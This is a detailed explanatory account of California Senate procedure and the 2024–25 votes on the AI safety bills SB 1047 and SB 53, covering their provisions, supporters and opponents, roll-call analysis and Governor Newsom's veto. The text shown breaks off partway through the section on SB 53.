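# The California Senate's votes on the AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53

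## How the California Senate passes a bill and accepts changes to it

In 2024 and 2025 the California State Senate voted four times on two bills about the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, introduced both. Senate Bill (SB) 1047 was meant to keep AI from being used for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or for making chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, according to Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The Senate passed it in May 2024 and accepted the State Assembly's changes in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they handle safety risks and to report on those risks to the state. The Senate passed an early version in May 2025 and accepted the Assembly's longer version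 in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

So each bill went through the Senate twice. The two votes have the same threshold and look similar on the record, but senators voted on different texts at different points in the year and had different choices.

### The members

The Senate has 40 members with four-year terms, and voters elect 20 of them every two years. The Assembly has 80 members with two-year terms, under the *Constitution of the State of California* (2017).

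Democrats had a large majority throughout. The California Senate's *Senate Daily File* (2024), the agenda for each day's session, lists 31 Democrats and 9 Republicans for 29 August 2024, the day of the second vote on SB 1047. Marie Alvarado-Gil had left the Democrats to become a Republican earlier that month, so Democrats held 32 seats and Republicans 8 at the first vote in May. For the first vote on SB 53, on 28 May 2025, the California Senate's *Senate Daily File* (2025) lists 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans. There had been an election in between, and 13 of the 40 senators were new since the previous August. Even with 30 seats, Democrats could pass an ordinary bill without Republican votes if nine of their own members did not support it.

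### Third reading

After the Appropriations Committee reviews a bill's cost and approves it, the bill goes to the bottom of the second reading list and then to the bottom of the third reading list. The readings are now mostly a formality, but at third reading the whole chamber debates the bill and votes on whether to pass it.

The California Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate* (2025) prohibit the chamber from taking up a bill until each senator has the latest text and a floor analysis, a staff summary from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The President pro Tempore, the senator who leads the chamber (Mike McGuire in both years), can waive the analysis. The *California Constitution* also requires a bill to have been in print and online in its final form for at least 72 hours before the vote, with an exception for declared emergencies.

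Debate on a bill follows a fixed order. The secretary reads the bill's number, author and title, and the author explains the bill and asks for an aye vote. Any other senator may then speak, but no more than twice without permission. The author has the right to speak last, and then the secretary calls the roll.

### Why 21 votes

A bill passes only if a majority of each house's full membership votes for it, regardless of how many members are present. According to the California Budget & Policy Center, an ordinary bill needs 21 ayes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly. If 20 senators vote aye and the other 20 are absent, the bill fails even though no one voted against it.

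Not voting therefore has the same effect on whether a bill passes as voting no. The two may still differ politically, since a senator who doesn't vote has not gone on record against a colleague's bill. The official entry, "no vote recorded", covers both senators who were absent and senators who were present but didn't vote. Tracking services sometimes make distinctions that this entry doesn't support. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a page on SB 1047, gives the May 2024 vote as 32 to 1 and lists the remaining seven senators under "Abs", with none under "NV" for not voting.

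Formally, senators are not free to abstain. Other senators can require a member who declines to vote to explain why, and the member must vote unless the Senate excuses them. But unrecorded votes are common, so it would be a mistake to infer much from any one of them without other evidence, such as a statement from the senator.

### How the roll works

The secretary calls the names in alphabetical order, and each senator in the chamber answers "aye" or "no". Many miss their names on the first call. CalMatters' *Senate Floor*, a transcript of a session late in the 2024 legislative year, shows the presiding senator, Steven Bradford, repeatedly asking the secretary to call the absent members. On one bill, about the earnings of children who appear in family videos, the secretary called the missing names twice more before Bradford announced 37 ayes and no noes.

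When that isn't enough, the author can "move the call". Formally, during a call of the Senate, the presiding officer orders the doors closed, members need written permission to leave, and the sergeant at arms can fetch absentees. In practice, a call holds a vote open. When Senator Thomas Umberg moved the call on a bill in the same session, Bradford went on to the next item. An author stuck at 19 or 20 ayes can use the time to find colleagues elsewhere in the building or persuade those who held back. Once the chamber lifts the call, the secretary completes the roll and the presiding officer announces the result. Senators can change their votes until that announcement.

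Senators generally can't add or change a vote after the result is announced. California Government Code section 9925 prohibits this in either house unless four-fifths of the house consents, and Senate Rule 44 prohibits it with one exception. The President pro Tempore and the Minority Floor Leader, whose duties often take them away from their desks, may have their votes added later the same day if nobody objects and the outcome stays the same. An announced Senate count can grow by at most two votes under that rule.

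Unlike senators, Assembly members can change their votes afterwards if that doesn't change whether the bill passed, according to the California Globe, a news site covering state politics. Counts in press reports can therefore differ considerably from the permanent record. Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) gave the Assembly's vote on SB 1047 as 41 to 7, while the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 ayes. Neither number is necessarily a mistake. Forty-one is the minimum for passage, so the presiding officer most likely announced the result as soon as the bill had enough votes, and other members added theirs later. Where counts conflict, the house's journal is the one to use; the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for that day carries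 the label "Official record of rollcall votes".

### Coming back from the Assembly

After the Senate passes a bill, the bill goes to the Assembly unless a senator has asked for the vote to be taken again. The Assembly has its own committees and floor vote, and it can rewrite the bill. If the Assembly passes the bill with amendments, the bill returns to the Senate, because both houses must agree on the same text.

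In a second vote, called concurrence, the Senate decides whether to accept the Assembly's amendments. Under the California Legislature's *Joint Rules of the Senate and Assembly* (2025), which carry over the procedure used in 2023–24, the Senate can either "concur" in the amendments or "refuse to concur". Senators cannot rewrite the Assembly's text at this stage or accept only part of it. A senator who thinks the Assembly badly weakened the bill and a senator who never wanted a bill may both vote no, and the roll call doesn't record their reasons. The joint rules also treat concurrence as the vote on final passage, so an ordinary bill again needs 21 ayes, and a senator who voted aye in May can vote no in August.

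If the Senate refuses the changes, each house appoints three members to a conference committee, two from the side that won its vote on the disputed point and one from the side that lost, if there was one. At least two members from each house must agree on the committee's report. Both houses then vote on the report, which they cannot amend. If either house rejects it, they can try again with new members, up to three committees per bill.

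Bills at the end of a session don't have time for this process. A conference report has to arrive at least three calendar days before the Legislature's recess is scheduled to begin. The Senate voted on the Assembly's version of SB 1047 on 29 August 2024, two days before the session ended. If it had refused that version, the bill could not have passed that session unless both houses had suspended their rules. SB 53 also came back at the very end of the 2025 sittings, but 2025 was the first half of a two-year session, so the houses could have returned to their disagreement in January.

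### What a senator sees before concurrence

Bills that return from the Assembly appear in the Daily File under "unfinished business". The California Senate's *Senate Supplemental File #3* (2025), an addition to the agenda for Friday 12 September 2025, lists SB 53 as item 153. The entry is less than a page long and opens with the bill's number, Wiener's name and the description "An act relating to artificial intelligence."

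Two paragraphs by the Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's lawyers, come next. One describes the bill the Senate passed, which included a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, and protections for whistleblowers at AI developers. The other describes the new act the Assembly added, under which large developers must publish a safety framework and certain risk assessments must go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three lines follow. "Vote: 21" is the number of ayes required. "Substantial substantive change: yes" means the bill differs substantially from the one senators voted for. The last line gives the earlier Senate result, 37 ayes and no noes.

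The entry gives a busy senator a fair idea of what changed but little help in judging whether the change was wise, because it doesn't list supporters and opponents or describe their arguments. Those are in the floor analysis, which the rules also require for concurrence votes. Sometimes senators don't have the digest. Several neighbouring entries contain only the words "Digest of Assembly Amendments Pending", as does the first entry in the California Senate's *Senate Supplemental File #2* (2024) for the last day of the 2024 session. The joint rules allow a vote in that case as long as members have the analysis.

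If the analysis shows that the Assembly has rewritten a bill, the Senate's rules require it to go to the Rules Committee, a five-member panel led by the President pro Tempore. That committee can send the bill to a policy committee, recommend a floor vote or hold the bill. Bradford announced two such referrals at the start of the 2024 session that CalMatters transcribed.

### The governor and the two-thirds override

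After the Senate votes to concur, its record lists the bill as "Ordered to engrossing and enrolling" (California Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2024). Enrolling means preparing the final copy. Staff print the bill without the marks that show amendments and check it against what the two houses approved. The chief administrative officer of each house then signs it, and it goes to the governor.

The governor can sign a bill into law or veto it by returning it with his objections to the house where it began, which was the Senate for both of Wiener's bills. Under the *California Constitution*, the Legislature can override a veto if two-thirds of the members of each house, 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, vote to pass the bill again. As with ordinary passage, the fraction is of all seats, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the bill. Democrats held more than 27 Senate seats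 in both years, so they could have reached the Senate's threshold without Republican votes, but they would have had to vote against a governor of their own party.

### The crush before each deadline

The four votes cluster around two deadlines in the legislative year. In 2025 each house had until 6 June to pass bills that had started there, and until 12 September to pass all other bills. The Senate's calendar kept the week before the first deadline and the eleven days up to the second almost entirely free of committee meetings so that members could be on the floor. The 2024 session ended on 31 August. Governor Newsom then had until 30 September 2024 to act on that year's bills, according to MultiState's *California Lawmakers Send 21 AI Bills to the Governor*. The Senate's tentative calendar gave 12 October as his deadline for 2025.

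The length of the Daily File roughly indicates the Senate's workload. On 28 May 2025, nine days before the June deadline, Senate bills awaiting third reading filled 286 pages. On 29 August 2024 they filled only one page, but unfinished business filled 91 and Assembly bills awaiting third reading another 106. The file for 12 September 2025 includes entries dated 13 September.

The Senate can suspend some of these limits. In another session that CalMatters transcribed, the presiding senator suspended a committee deadline for one Assembly bill, and no one objected. The 72-hour rule is in the constitution and cannot be suspended this way, so the last changes to a bill must be ready about three days before the final vote. In the five days before either deadline, the Senate may also limit how many members speak on a bill and for how long, if it treats both sides equally, so a short debate then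 is weak evidence that senators had little to say.

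## SB 1047 passes the Senate 32 to 1 in May 2024

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 on 16 May 2024, and the full Senate voted on it on 21 May. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which collects the bill's successive texts and analyses, shows that the committee's minor amendments removed three tasks from a proposed state office and left AI developers' duties unchanged. Those duties were stricter in several respects than the ones senators saw in August, after the Assembly had rewritten the bill.

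### Which models the bill covered

The bill regulated "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps). It was also covered if its developer used enough computing power that one could reasonably expect the model to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

The May text had no cost threshold. Later versions added one, but in May the often-repeated figure of $100 million was only an estimate of what such training would cost. Wiener used it that way when he presented the bill at an earlier stage, according to a CalMatters transcript. Without a cost threshold, the law could have covered cheaper models a few years later, because the second test used a fixed 2024 standard of performance and developers learn to get more out of the same computing power.

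A developer's duties depended largely on whether its model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that it could make certain disasters, which the bill called critical harms, much easier to cause. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime, and other threats of similar severity. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out.

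### The exemption and the duties without it

The May text allowed, but did not require, a developer to decide before training a covered model whether the model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". An earlier version had called this a "positive safety determination" and required developers to consider it. To claim the exemption, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. That judgement had to include a safety margin and account for changes others might make after training, such as connecting the model to new tools or removing its safeguards.

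In practice, a developer could claim an exemption before training only by comparing the new model with another that either already had an exemption or fell outside the law and plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The new model had to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks and be no more capable in general. A company about to train the most capable model so far would have had no suitable model for comparison, but it could still claim an exemption after training if its tests supported one. A developer who made an honest mistake about an exemption stayed within the law by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and switching the model off until it met the other requirements.

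Before training a model, a developer without an exemption had to protect it from theft, including by sophisticated attackers. The developer also had to follow guidance from the new state office and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as well as the best practices of comparable developers. It had to write a safety and security protocol with tests that outsiders could repeat. It could not start training if there was still an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. A similar rule applied before release.

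The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model, including all copies and derivatives on computers in the possession of "a person". The text didn't limit "a person" to the developer, so it was unclear whether a company that released a model for anyone to download would have to be able to shut down other people's copies.

The definition of a derivative raised a related problem for open-source developers. It included modified and unmodified copies of a model and excluded only "an entirely independently trained" model. The May text required developers to take reasonable precautions against someone using a derivative to cause a critical harm, and it set no point at which responsibility passed to another company that retrained the model.

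The bill required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company was complying. The certificate had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the safety protocol would not be enough. Developers claiming an exemption also had to submit a certificate under penalty of perjury. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model.

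### Enforcement and CalCompute

These certificates and reports would go to a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology. The division would publish summaries of the certificates, issue safety guidance, advise the Attorney General on possible violations and charge fees to cover its costs. An advisory committee would help the governor judge when AI had created a state of emergency. The Appropriations Committee had removed three other tasks: running confidential forums where developers could share safety practices, giving the Legislature technical advice and monitoring AI risks and markets.

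Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill's enforcement section. A court could fine a developer up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. The court could also award damages, order a full shutdown or, after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, order the developer to delete the model. Fines and deletion orders would not apply to violations before 2026.

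Under the bill, developers could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General about suspected violations, or retaliate against them for doing so. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on hazardous capabilities had the same protection. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give monthly updates to the person who complained.

The bill placed some duties on companies that operate very large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have to check the customer's identity, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down in an emergency. Operators, and developers that sold access to covered models, would also have to publish their prices and not discriminate unlawfully between customers.

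The Department of Technology would hire consultants to create CalCompute, which was meant for AI safety research and "equitable innovation". That part of the bill would take effect only if the Legislature funded it in a budget. The May text still let the department accept private donations, although the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, had warned that they would probably come from the companies the bill regulated and could give those companies influence over the project.

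### Who was for it and who was against it

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, written that spring before the May amendments, lists 41 supporters. Three were sponsors, which in California means outside groups that promote a bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and Encode Justice. Most of the others were AI safety organisations, small technology companies and investors, but one was an ironworkers' union council. The nine opponents were all business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. None of the best-known AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google or Meta, appears under its own name on either list.

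Supporters argued that the next generation of models might pose dangers that existing ones did not. The Center for AI Safety quoted METR, a nonprofit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying it was "no longer obvious" that more capable systems would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. Encode Justice added that no publicly known model yet exceeded the threshold and that the bill mostly required what leading companies already did.

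A coalition of industry associations objected mainly that the bill would duplicate federal work and that it applied to customers who fine-tuned someone else's model. President Biden's October 2023 executive order already required developers of the riskiest models to share safety test results with the government, and NIST was writing testing guidelines. The coalition thought a separate California standard, built on a new concept like "hazardous capability", would confuse developers without making anyone much safer.

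Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, praised CalCompute but argued that the bill would protect the largest companies from competition. Anyone who trained a covered model from scratch would face the full set of duties, while those who built on an existing model would not. The group expected fewer new models as a result. Wiener replied that the bill would affect only a handful of developers and that the vast majority of startups would have no new duties. Under the bill's May wording, that was probably true for the near future, but the performance test made it less certain for later years.

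### The vote on 21 May

The Senate took up SB 1047 late in a session that had begun that morning. Wiener opened by describing two goals, the responsible development of very powerful models and support for competition and innovation. According to the CalMatters transcript, he said the bill's supporters included two of the most cited machine-learning researchers of all time, AI startups, AI safety organisations and the Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce. He argued that California had to act because Congress was not acting and the future of Biden's executive order was in doubt.

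Wiener described the developers' duties as basic precautions, such as safety testing and cybersecurity. He did not mention the shutdown requirement, the perjury provisions, the fines or the new state office. He promised to keep taking suggestions from open-source developers and startups once the bill reached the Assembly, so that it would affect "only the truly largest and most powerful models".

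Steven Glazer, who was presiding, asked whether anyone else wanted to speak, and no one did. The secretary called the roll, then repeated the names of senators who had not responded, and Glazer announced 32 ayes and 1 no. The other seven senators had no recorded vote.

Neither the transcript nor LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) names the senator who voted no or the seven who did not vote, but one of the seven was almost certainly Ben Allen, a Democrat. Colleagues presented two of his bills that evening because his child was being born, and he did not answer any of the roll calls that the transcript records name by name.

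Because Allen was absent, the Senate's 32 Democrats could supply at most 31 of the 32 ayes, so at least one Republican must have voted for the bill. The totals don't show whether more did. Every Democrat except Allen may have voted aye, with one Republican in favor, one against and six not voting, or several Republicans may have voted aye while several Democrats did not vote.

That leaves some doubt about the "broad bipartisan support" that Economic Security California Action (2024), an affiliate of one of the sponsors, claimed for the bill the same day. The group's director, Teri Olle, said that public demand for regulation had prevailed "amid heavy pushback from the tech industry" and praised CalCompute as a way for researchers and startups to get computing power they could not afford.

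### How much agreement the vote showed

These vote totals for SB 1047 and the nearest bills before and after it, listed in voting order, help in judging the result. Unrecorded votes are the chamber's 40 seats minus the recorded votes.

| Bill | Subject | Ayes | Noes | Unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1016 | Health data on Latino groups | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| SB 1032 | Forgiving state housing loans | 31 | 7 | 2 |
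| **SB 1047** | **AI safety** | **32** | **1** | **7** |
| SB 1053 | Plastic grocery bags | 30 | 7 | 3 |
| SB 1180 | Payment for emergency services | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| SB 1182 | Climate and school buildings | 35 | 0 | 5 |

The comparison partly supports the idea of broad agreement. Republicans were willing to vote no that day, and some spoke at length against rules they considered bad for business. Brian Dahle, for example, opposed both the plastic bag bill and a bill on disclosing who owns companies. Nobody spoke at length against SB 1047, and it drew far fewer noes than the two contested bills next to it.

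Most of the seven senators with no recorded vote on SB 1047 were probably at the session. Thirty-eight senators voted on the housing bill immediately before it, so at least five of the seven had just voted. Some may have stepped out briefly, and others may have chosen not to vote. The bills that no senator voted against also had five or six unrecorded votes each, so SB 1047's seven was only slightly unusual.

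No senator had voted against the bill in committee, but two of the 11 members of the Judiciary Committee and five of the 16 members of the Governmental Organization Committee had no recorded vote. In the Appropriations Committee on 16 May, all five Democrats voted aye and the two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, did not vote, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024).

The organised opposition to SB 1047 makes it harder to see the vote as a consensus. Nine business groups had objected in writing before the first committee vote, mainly to the bill's definitions and its overlap with federal rules. No senator raised those objections on the floor, so the lopsided vote is weak evidence of whether senators thought the industry was wrong.

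Many senators also had reason to expect that the text would change after they voted. Later that evening the Senate took up SB 1446, a bill on self-checkout machines and workplace technology. Thomas Umberg said he would support it because its author, Lola Smallwood-Cuevas, had promised to remove the parts about artificial intelligence in the Assembly. He acknowledged that no one had seen the new wording in print, and Dahle complained about voting on language that senators hadn't seen. Henry Stern made a similar promise to amend his mosquito control bill, which passed 38 to 0.

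Wiener named no amendment, so his commitment was less specific than either of those. But it concerned which models the bill would cover, and every duty in the bill depended on that. A senator who liked the general idea but worried about startups could vote aye in May and wait to see what the Assembly did.

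## The Senate accepts the amended SB 1047 and Newsom vetoes it

The Assembly amended SB 1047 five times between 5 June and 22 August 2024, and the amendments changed much more than which models the bill covered. The number of no votes rose with each Assembly committee vote. According to FastDemocracy, the privacy committee approved the bill 8 to 0 in June, the judiciary committee 9 to 1 in July and the appropriations committee 11 to 3 in August.

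### What the Assembly changed

Much of the rewriting came late. The version of 3 July still had the Frontier Model Division and the certificates under penalty of perjury, as the official digests collected by CalMatters show. The amendments of 19 August removed both. These are the main differences between the text that senators passed in May and the one that came back to them:

| | May | August |
|---|---|---|
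| Models covered | Set by computing power or similar performance | Training must also cost over $100 million |
| Exemption before training | Yes, if the developer could rule out hazardous capabilities | None |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models |
| Yearly filing | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance to the Attorney General |
| Release forbidden if | There is an unreasonable risk that someone could use hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm | There is an unreasonable risk that the model will cause or materially enable a critical harm |
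| Main fines | For any violation | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Outside audit | None | Every year from 2026 |
| Full shutdown | All copies in the possession of "a person" | Models the developer controls |

The cost threshold was the main way the bill kept Wiener's May promise to startups. No existing model had reached the $100 million threshold, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. The law would cover a company that fine-tuned someone else's model only if it spent more than $10 million doing so, according to the news report *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*. This largely met the industry coalition's objection that the bill would burden customers who adapted existing models.

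The new standard of harm also favoured developers. In July the bill prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm. Almost any capable model can contribute something to a disaster, for example by explaining chemistry that is also in textbooks. The August text changed the wording to "will cause or materially enable", which requires the harm to be more than a possibility and the model's part in it to be significant. It also let developers train and evaluate a risky model, whereas the May text would have stopped them from starting.

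The August amendments did not give developers everything they wanted. They moved the start of yearly audits by an outside firm from 2028, the date in the July version, to 2026. The Attorney General could ask for the full audit report and safety protocol, but the public could not get either through a records request.

The new board had the narrow role of approving changes to the definition of a covered model, which the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, would update every year from 2027. The May text had required the Department of Technology to have consultants create CalCompute, but the amended bill only required a consortium to write a framework for it by January 2026.

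The summary in the California Senate's Daily File for 29 August omitted the audits, the cost threshold and the narrower fines. Senators had to read the bill or the floor analysis, dated 28 August, to learn about those changes. The summary did describe the end of the exemption, the perjury certificates and the division's reviews. It presented the shutdown capability and the written safety protocol as replacements, although the May version of the bill already imposed both duties on developers without an exemption.

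### Companies and politicians take sides

In the spring, the written opposition had come from business groups. ABC News reported that by late August it included OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture capital firms, which argued that safety rules should come from the federal government. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, stated the company's position in a letter to Wiener.

Prominent Democrats had also publicly opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) named former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, Representative Ro Khanna and San Francisco Mayor London Breed, who shared the industry's concern that it could weaken California's lead in AI. Like state Senator Wiener, Pelosi and Breed represented San Francisco.

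Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI with a reputation for caution, came to support the bill, though without enthusiasm. After Wiener accepted several of the amendments the company had asked for, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The company also said it could feasibly comply. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and now ran a competing company, endorsed the bill on 27 August, calling the decision a "tough call".

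CalMatters (2024) also listed former OpenAI employees turned whistleblowers and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the supporters. Wiener argued that the bill wrote into law the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden and other leaders. The Los Angeles Times editorial board endorsed the bill, while The Economist opposed it and called belief in catastrophic harm "quasi-religious", according to the blog post *sb 1047 final takes and also ab 3211*.

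### The Assembly's vote on 28 August

The official count in the Assembly was 48 ayes and 16 noes, and FastDemocracy lists another 15 members as not voting. At least one Republican, Devon Mathis, spoke for the bill. He said big technology companies should have to follow some kind of rule, and he worried about failures of the power grid and water systems.

Besides Bloomberg Law's 41 to 7, news reports that week gave the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, 48 to 15 and 49 to 15. These could all be accurate counts from different moments, since Assembly members can add or change votes late. The bare majority of 41 explains why ABC News wrote that the bill "squeaked by".

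The totals suggest that the counts with 41 ayes came first, since they include only 48 and 50 votes. The 48 to 15 count came next, with 63 votes. The last two counts, 49 to 15 and 48 to 16, both total 64, as would happen if one member switched from aye to no. The bill therefore ended the day with a comfortable majority, but not the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

### The Senate concurs on 29 August

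The Senate handled 107 bills the next day. SB 1047 was item 71 on the file, and Steven Bradford was presiding when Wiener presented it. His speech was five sentences long, including his thanks and request for an aye vote.

According to the CalMatters transcript, Wiener said the Assembly had "significantly narrowed requirements imposed on developers". He mentioned changes to the civil penalties, the removal of some criminal penalties, simpler rules for court orders and the use of an existing agency instead of a new one. He did not mention the new audits or the Board of Frontier Models that the bill would have created. He also did not repeat his argument from May that California had to act because Congress was not.

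Bradford asked for discussion, and there was none. The Senate then accepted the Assembly's amendments by a vote of 29 to 9.

The permanent record lists 30 ayes and 9 noes. Only two leaders may add a vote late. One of them, Minority Leader Brian Jones, voted no, so the extra aye most likely came from the other, Mike McGuire.

Senators rarely debated bills that day, and most authors got their votes after a minute or less. But opponents could have spoken. The Republicans Roger Niello and Brian Dahle voted against SB 1047 without giving a reason, yet minutes later both explained why they would vote for Bradford's bill, which concerned land taken from owners for racially motivated reasons. Niello said amendments had dealt with his earlier objection to that bill.

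### Who voted no

Eight of the nine senators who voted no were Republicans: Marie Alvarado-Gil, Brian Dahle, Shannon Grove, Brian Jones, Janet Nguyen, Roger Niello, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Kelly Seyarto. The ninth was Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park in Silicon Valley. Scott Wilk was the only Republican to vote yes. Dave Min, a Democrat, had no vote recorded.

Alvarado-Gil had changed parties earlier that month, so counting her as a Democrat would make the opposition look more bipartisan than it was.

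Nine noes was a common result that day. Wiener's bill on street design passed 31 to 9, and his bill on health data about sexual orientation and gender identity passed 30 to 9. SB 1047 had caused unusually little controversy in May, but now it divided the chamber mostly by party. Republicans did not vote against every rule for AI. Becker's SB 942, meant to help people identify AI-generated content, passed 34 to 2 earlier in the same session.

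The May record is missing names, which makes it hard to follow each senator from one vote to the next. Only one senator voted no in May, so at least eight of the nine August noes were new. Some of these senators had not voted in May, and others must have switched from aye. Eight senators did not vote aye in May, and one of them was almost certainly Ben Allen, who voted aye in August. If so, at most seven of the nine noes came from that group, and at least two had voted for the bill in May.

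In the Appropriations Committee on 16 May, Becker voted aye while Jones and Seyarto did not vote, according to Open States. All three voted no in August. Becker gave no reason on the floor for his change. One possible explanation is his district, where many technology companies and investors are based. The amendments don't easily explain the change, since most of them gave the industry something it had asked for.

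### Newsom's reasons

The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September, a day before his deadline. CalMatters (2024) counted it among 183 bills he vetoed that year, about 18 percent of those he acted on after the Legislature adjourned. Newsom objected to the cost to the state in many of his other veto messages that month, but he did not mention the budget in this one.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. The objection is fair, because developers keep getting more out of the same computing power. But a bill that covered smaller models would also have covered the startups that Wiener had spent the summer trying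 to exclude, and Newsom did not say how he would regulate those models without also regulating the startups.

Newsom also faulted the bill for ignoring how people use a model. It did not distinguish AI that handles sensitive data or critical decisions from AI that does something trivial. In his view, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. His criticism applies better to harms that depend on how a model is used, such as unfair treatment of loan applicants, than to harms that depend on what it is able to do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer has to check for that ability before release, when nobody yet knows who the users will be.

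Newsom also objected that the bill did not rest on enough evidence. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, apparently meaning a study of how their abilities are developing. He pointed to guidance that the federal U.S. AI Safety Institute was preparing and to state agencies' studies of the risks to infrastructure. He did not say what finding would have been enough for him to sign.

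Newsom stressed the need to keep up with the technology throughout his message. The August text partly addressed this by having the Government Operations Agency revise the definition of a covered model every year, but the first revision was not due until 2027, and AI could change a lot in those two years. Newsom didn't discuss the agency's power to revise the definition. He mentioned the new board only to describe it as overseeing the development of large models, which was broader than its role of approving regulations.

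In his veto message, Newsom also rejected some of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve and with those who thought the state had no role in national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. OpenAI, Google and Meta got the veto they wanted, but Newsom did not accept their main argument, that the federal government should write the rules.

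The day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed another Wiener bill, SB 961, which would have required new cars to warn speeding drivers. He objected that it would create a "patchwork of regulations" and undermine federal vehicle standards, according to the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024). He could have made a similar objection to SB 1047, although there was no comparable federal law on AI for it to undermine.

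### The replies

Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity" for California to lead on technology as it had on data privacy and net neutrality, and said everyone was less safe as a result, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom* quotes him as saying that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". His reply was about the harm of having no law at all, which is compatible with Newsom's claim that this bill was the wrong law.

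In the statement *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Newsom had given up the country's "most promising opportunity" to put guardrails on AI.

Pelosi thanked Newsom for protecting the chances of small entrepreneurs and academics against "big tech". Her praise seems odd because the August text exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on training a model, and Google and Meta opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce was also grateful. Its president, Jennifer Barrera, argued that the bill would have stifled innovation but expected work on new standards in 2025, according to CalChamber (2024).

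Newsom promised to work with the Legislature on another approach, and on the day of the veto he announced several AI initiatives, including a group of experts to advise the state.

### Why the Legislature did not override the veto

In August the bill had won more than enough support for an override in one house and too little in the other:

| House | Ayes in August | Needed to override | Difference |
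|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 30 | 27 | 3 more than needed |
| Assembly | 48 | 54 | 6 too few |

Fifteen Assembly members had not voted on the bill, and six of them could have supplied the missing votes for an override if every earlier supporter had stayed. But most of those supporters were Democrats, like Newsom, so fewer members would probably have voted to override his veto than voted for the bill in August.

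After the veto, the Senate's file for 8 October listed SB 1047 as item 62. The formal question was whether the bill should become law despite the governor's objections, and 27 votes were required to pass it. Every other vetoed Senate bill in the file has the same wording, so the entry is not evidence of a campaign to revive SB 1047.

The calendar also made an override attempt unlikely. Micheli (2024), in *Considering Vetoed Bills in California*, explained that the Legislature was already in recess and would have had to call itself back before the session ended on 30 November. The members who took office on 2 December could not vote on vetoes from the previous session. According to CalMatters, the Legislature had not overridden a governor's veto since 1979.

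Neither house voted on overriding the veto of SB 1047. The last entry in the bill's official history, dated the day of the veto, is "Consideration of Governor's veto pending."

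## SB 53 goes from a unanimous vote to a divided one and becomes law

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, a little over three months after the veto. That spring the bill contained only two parts of SB 1047: protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and the plan for CalCompute.

### What the Senate passed in May

The whistleblower rules covered companies that had trained at least one foundation model, a general-purpose AI model, with computing power costing $100 million or more. If an employee believed that the company's work posed a "critical risk", or that the company had misled people about how it managed one, the company could not stop the employee from telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or a colleague with the power to investigate, or retaliate for it. If the employee sued, the company had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it had independent, legitimate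 reasons for its actions.

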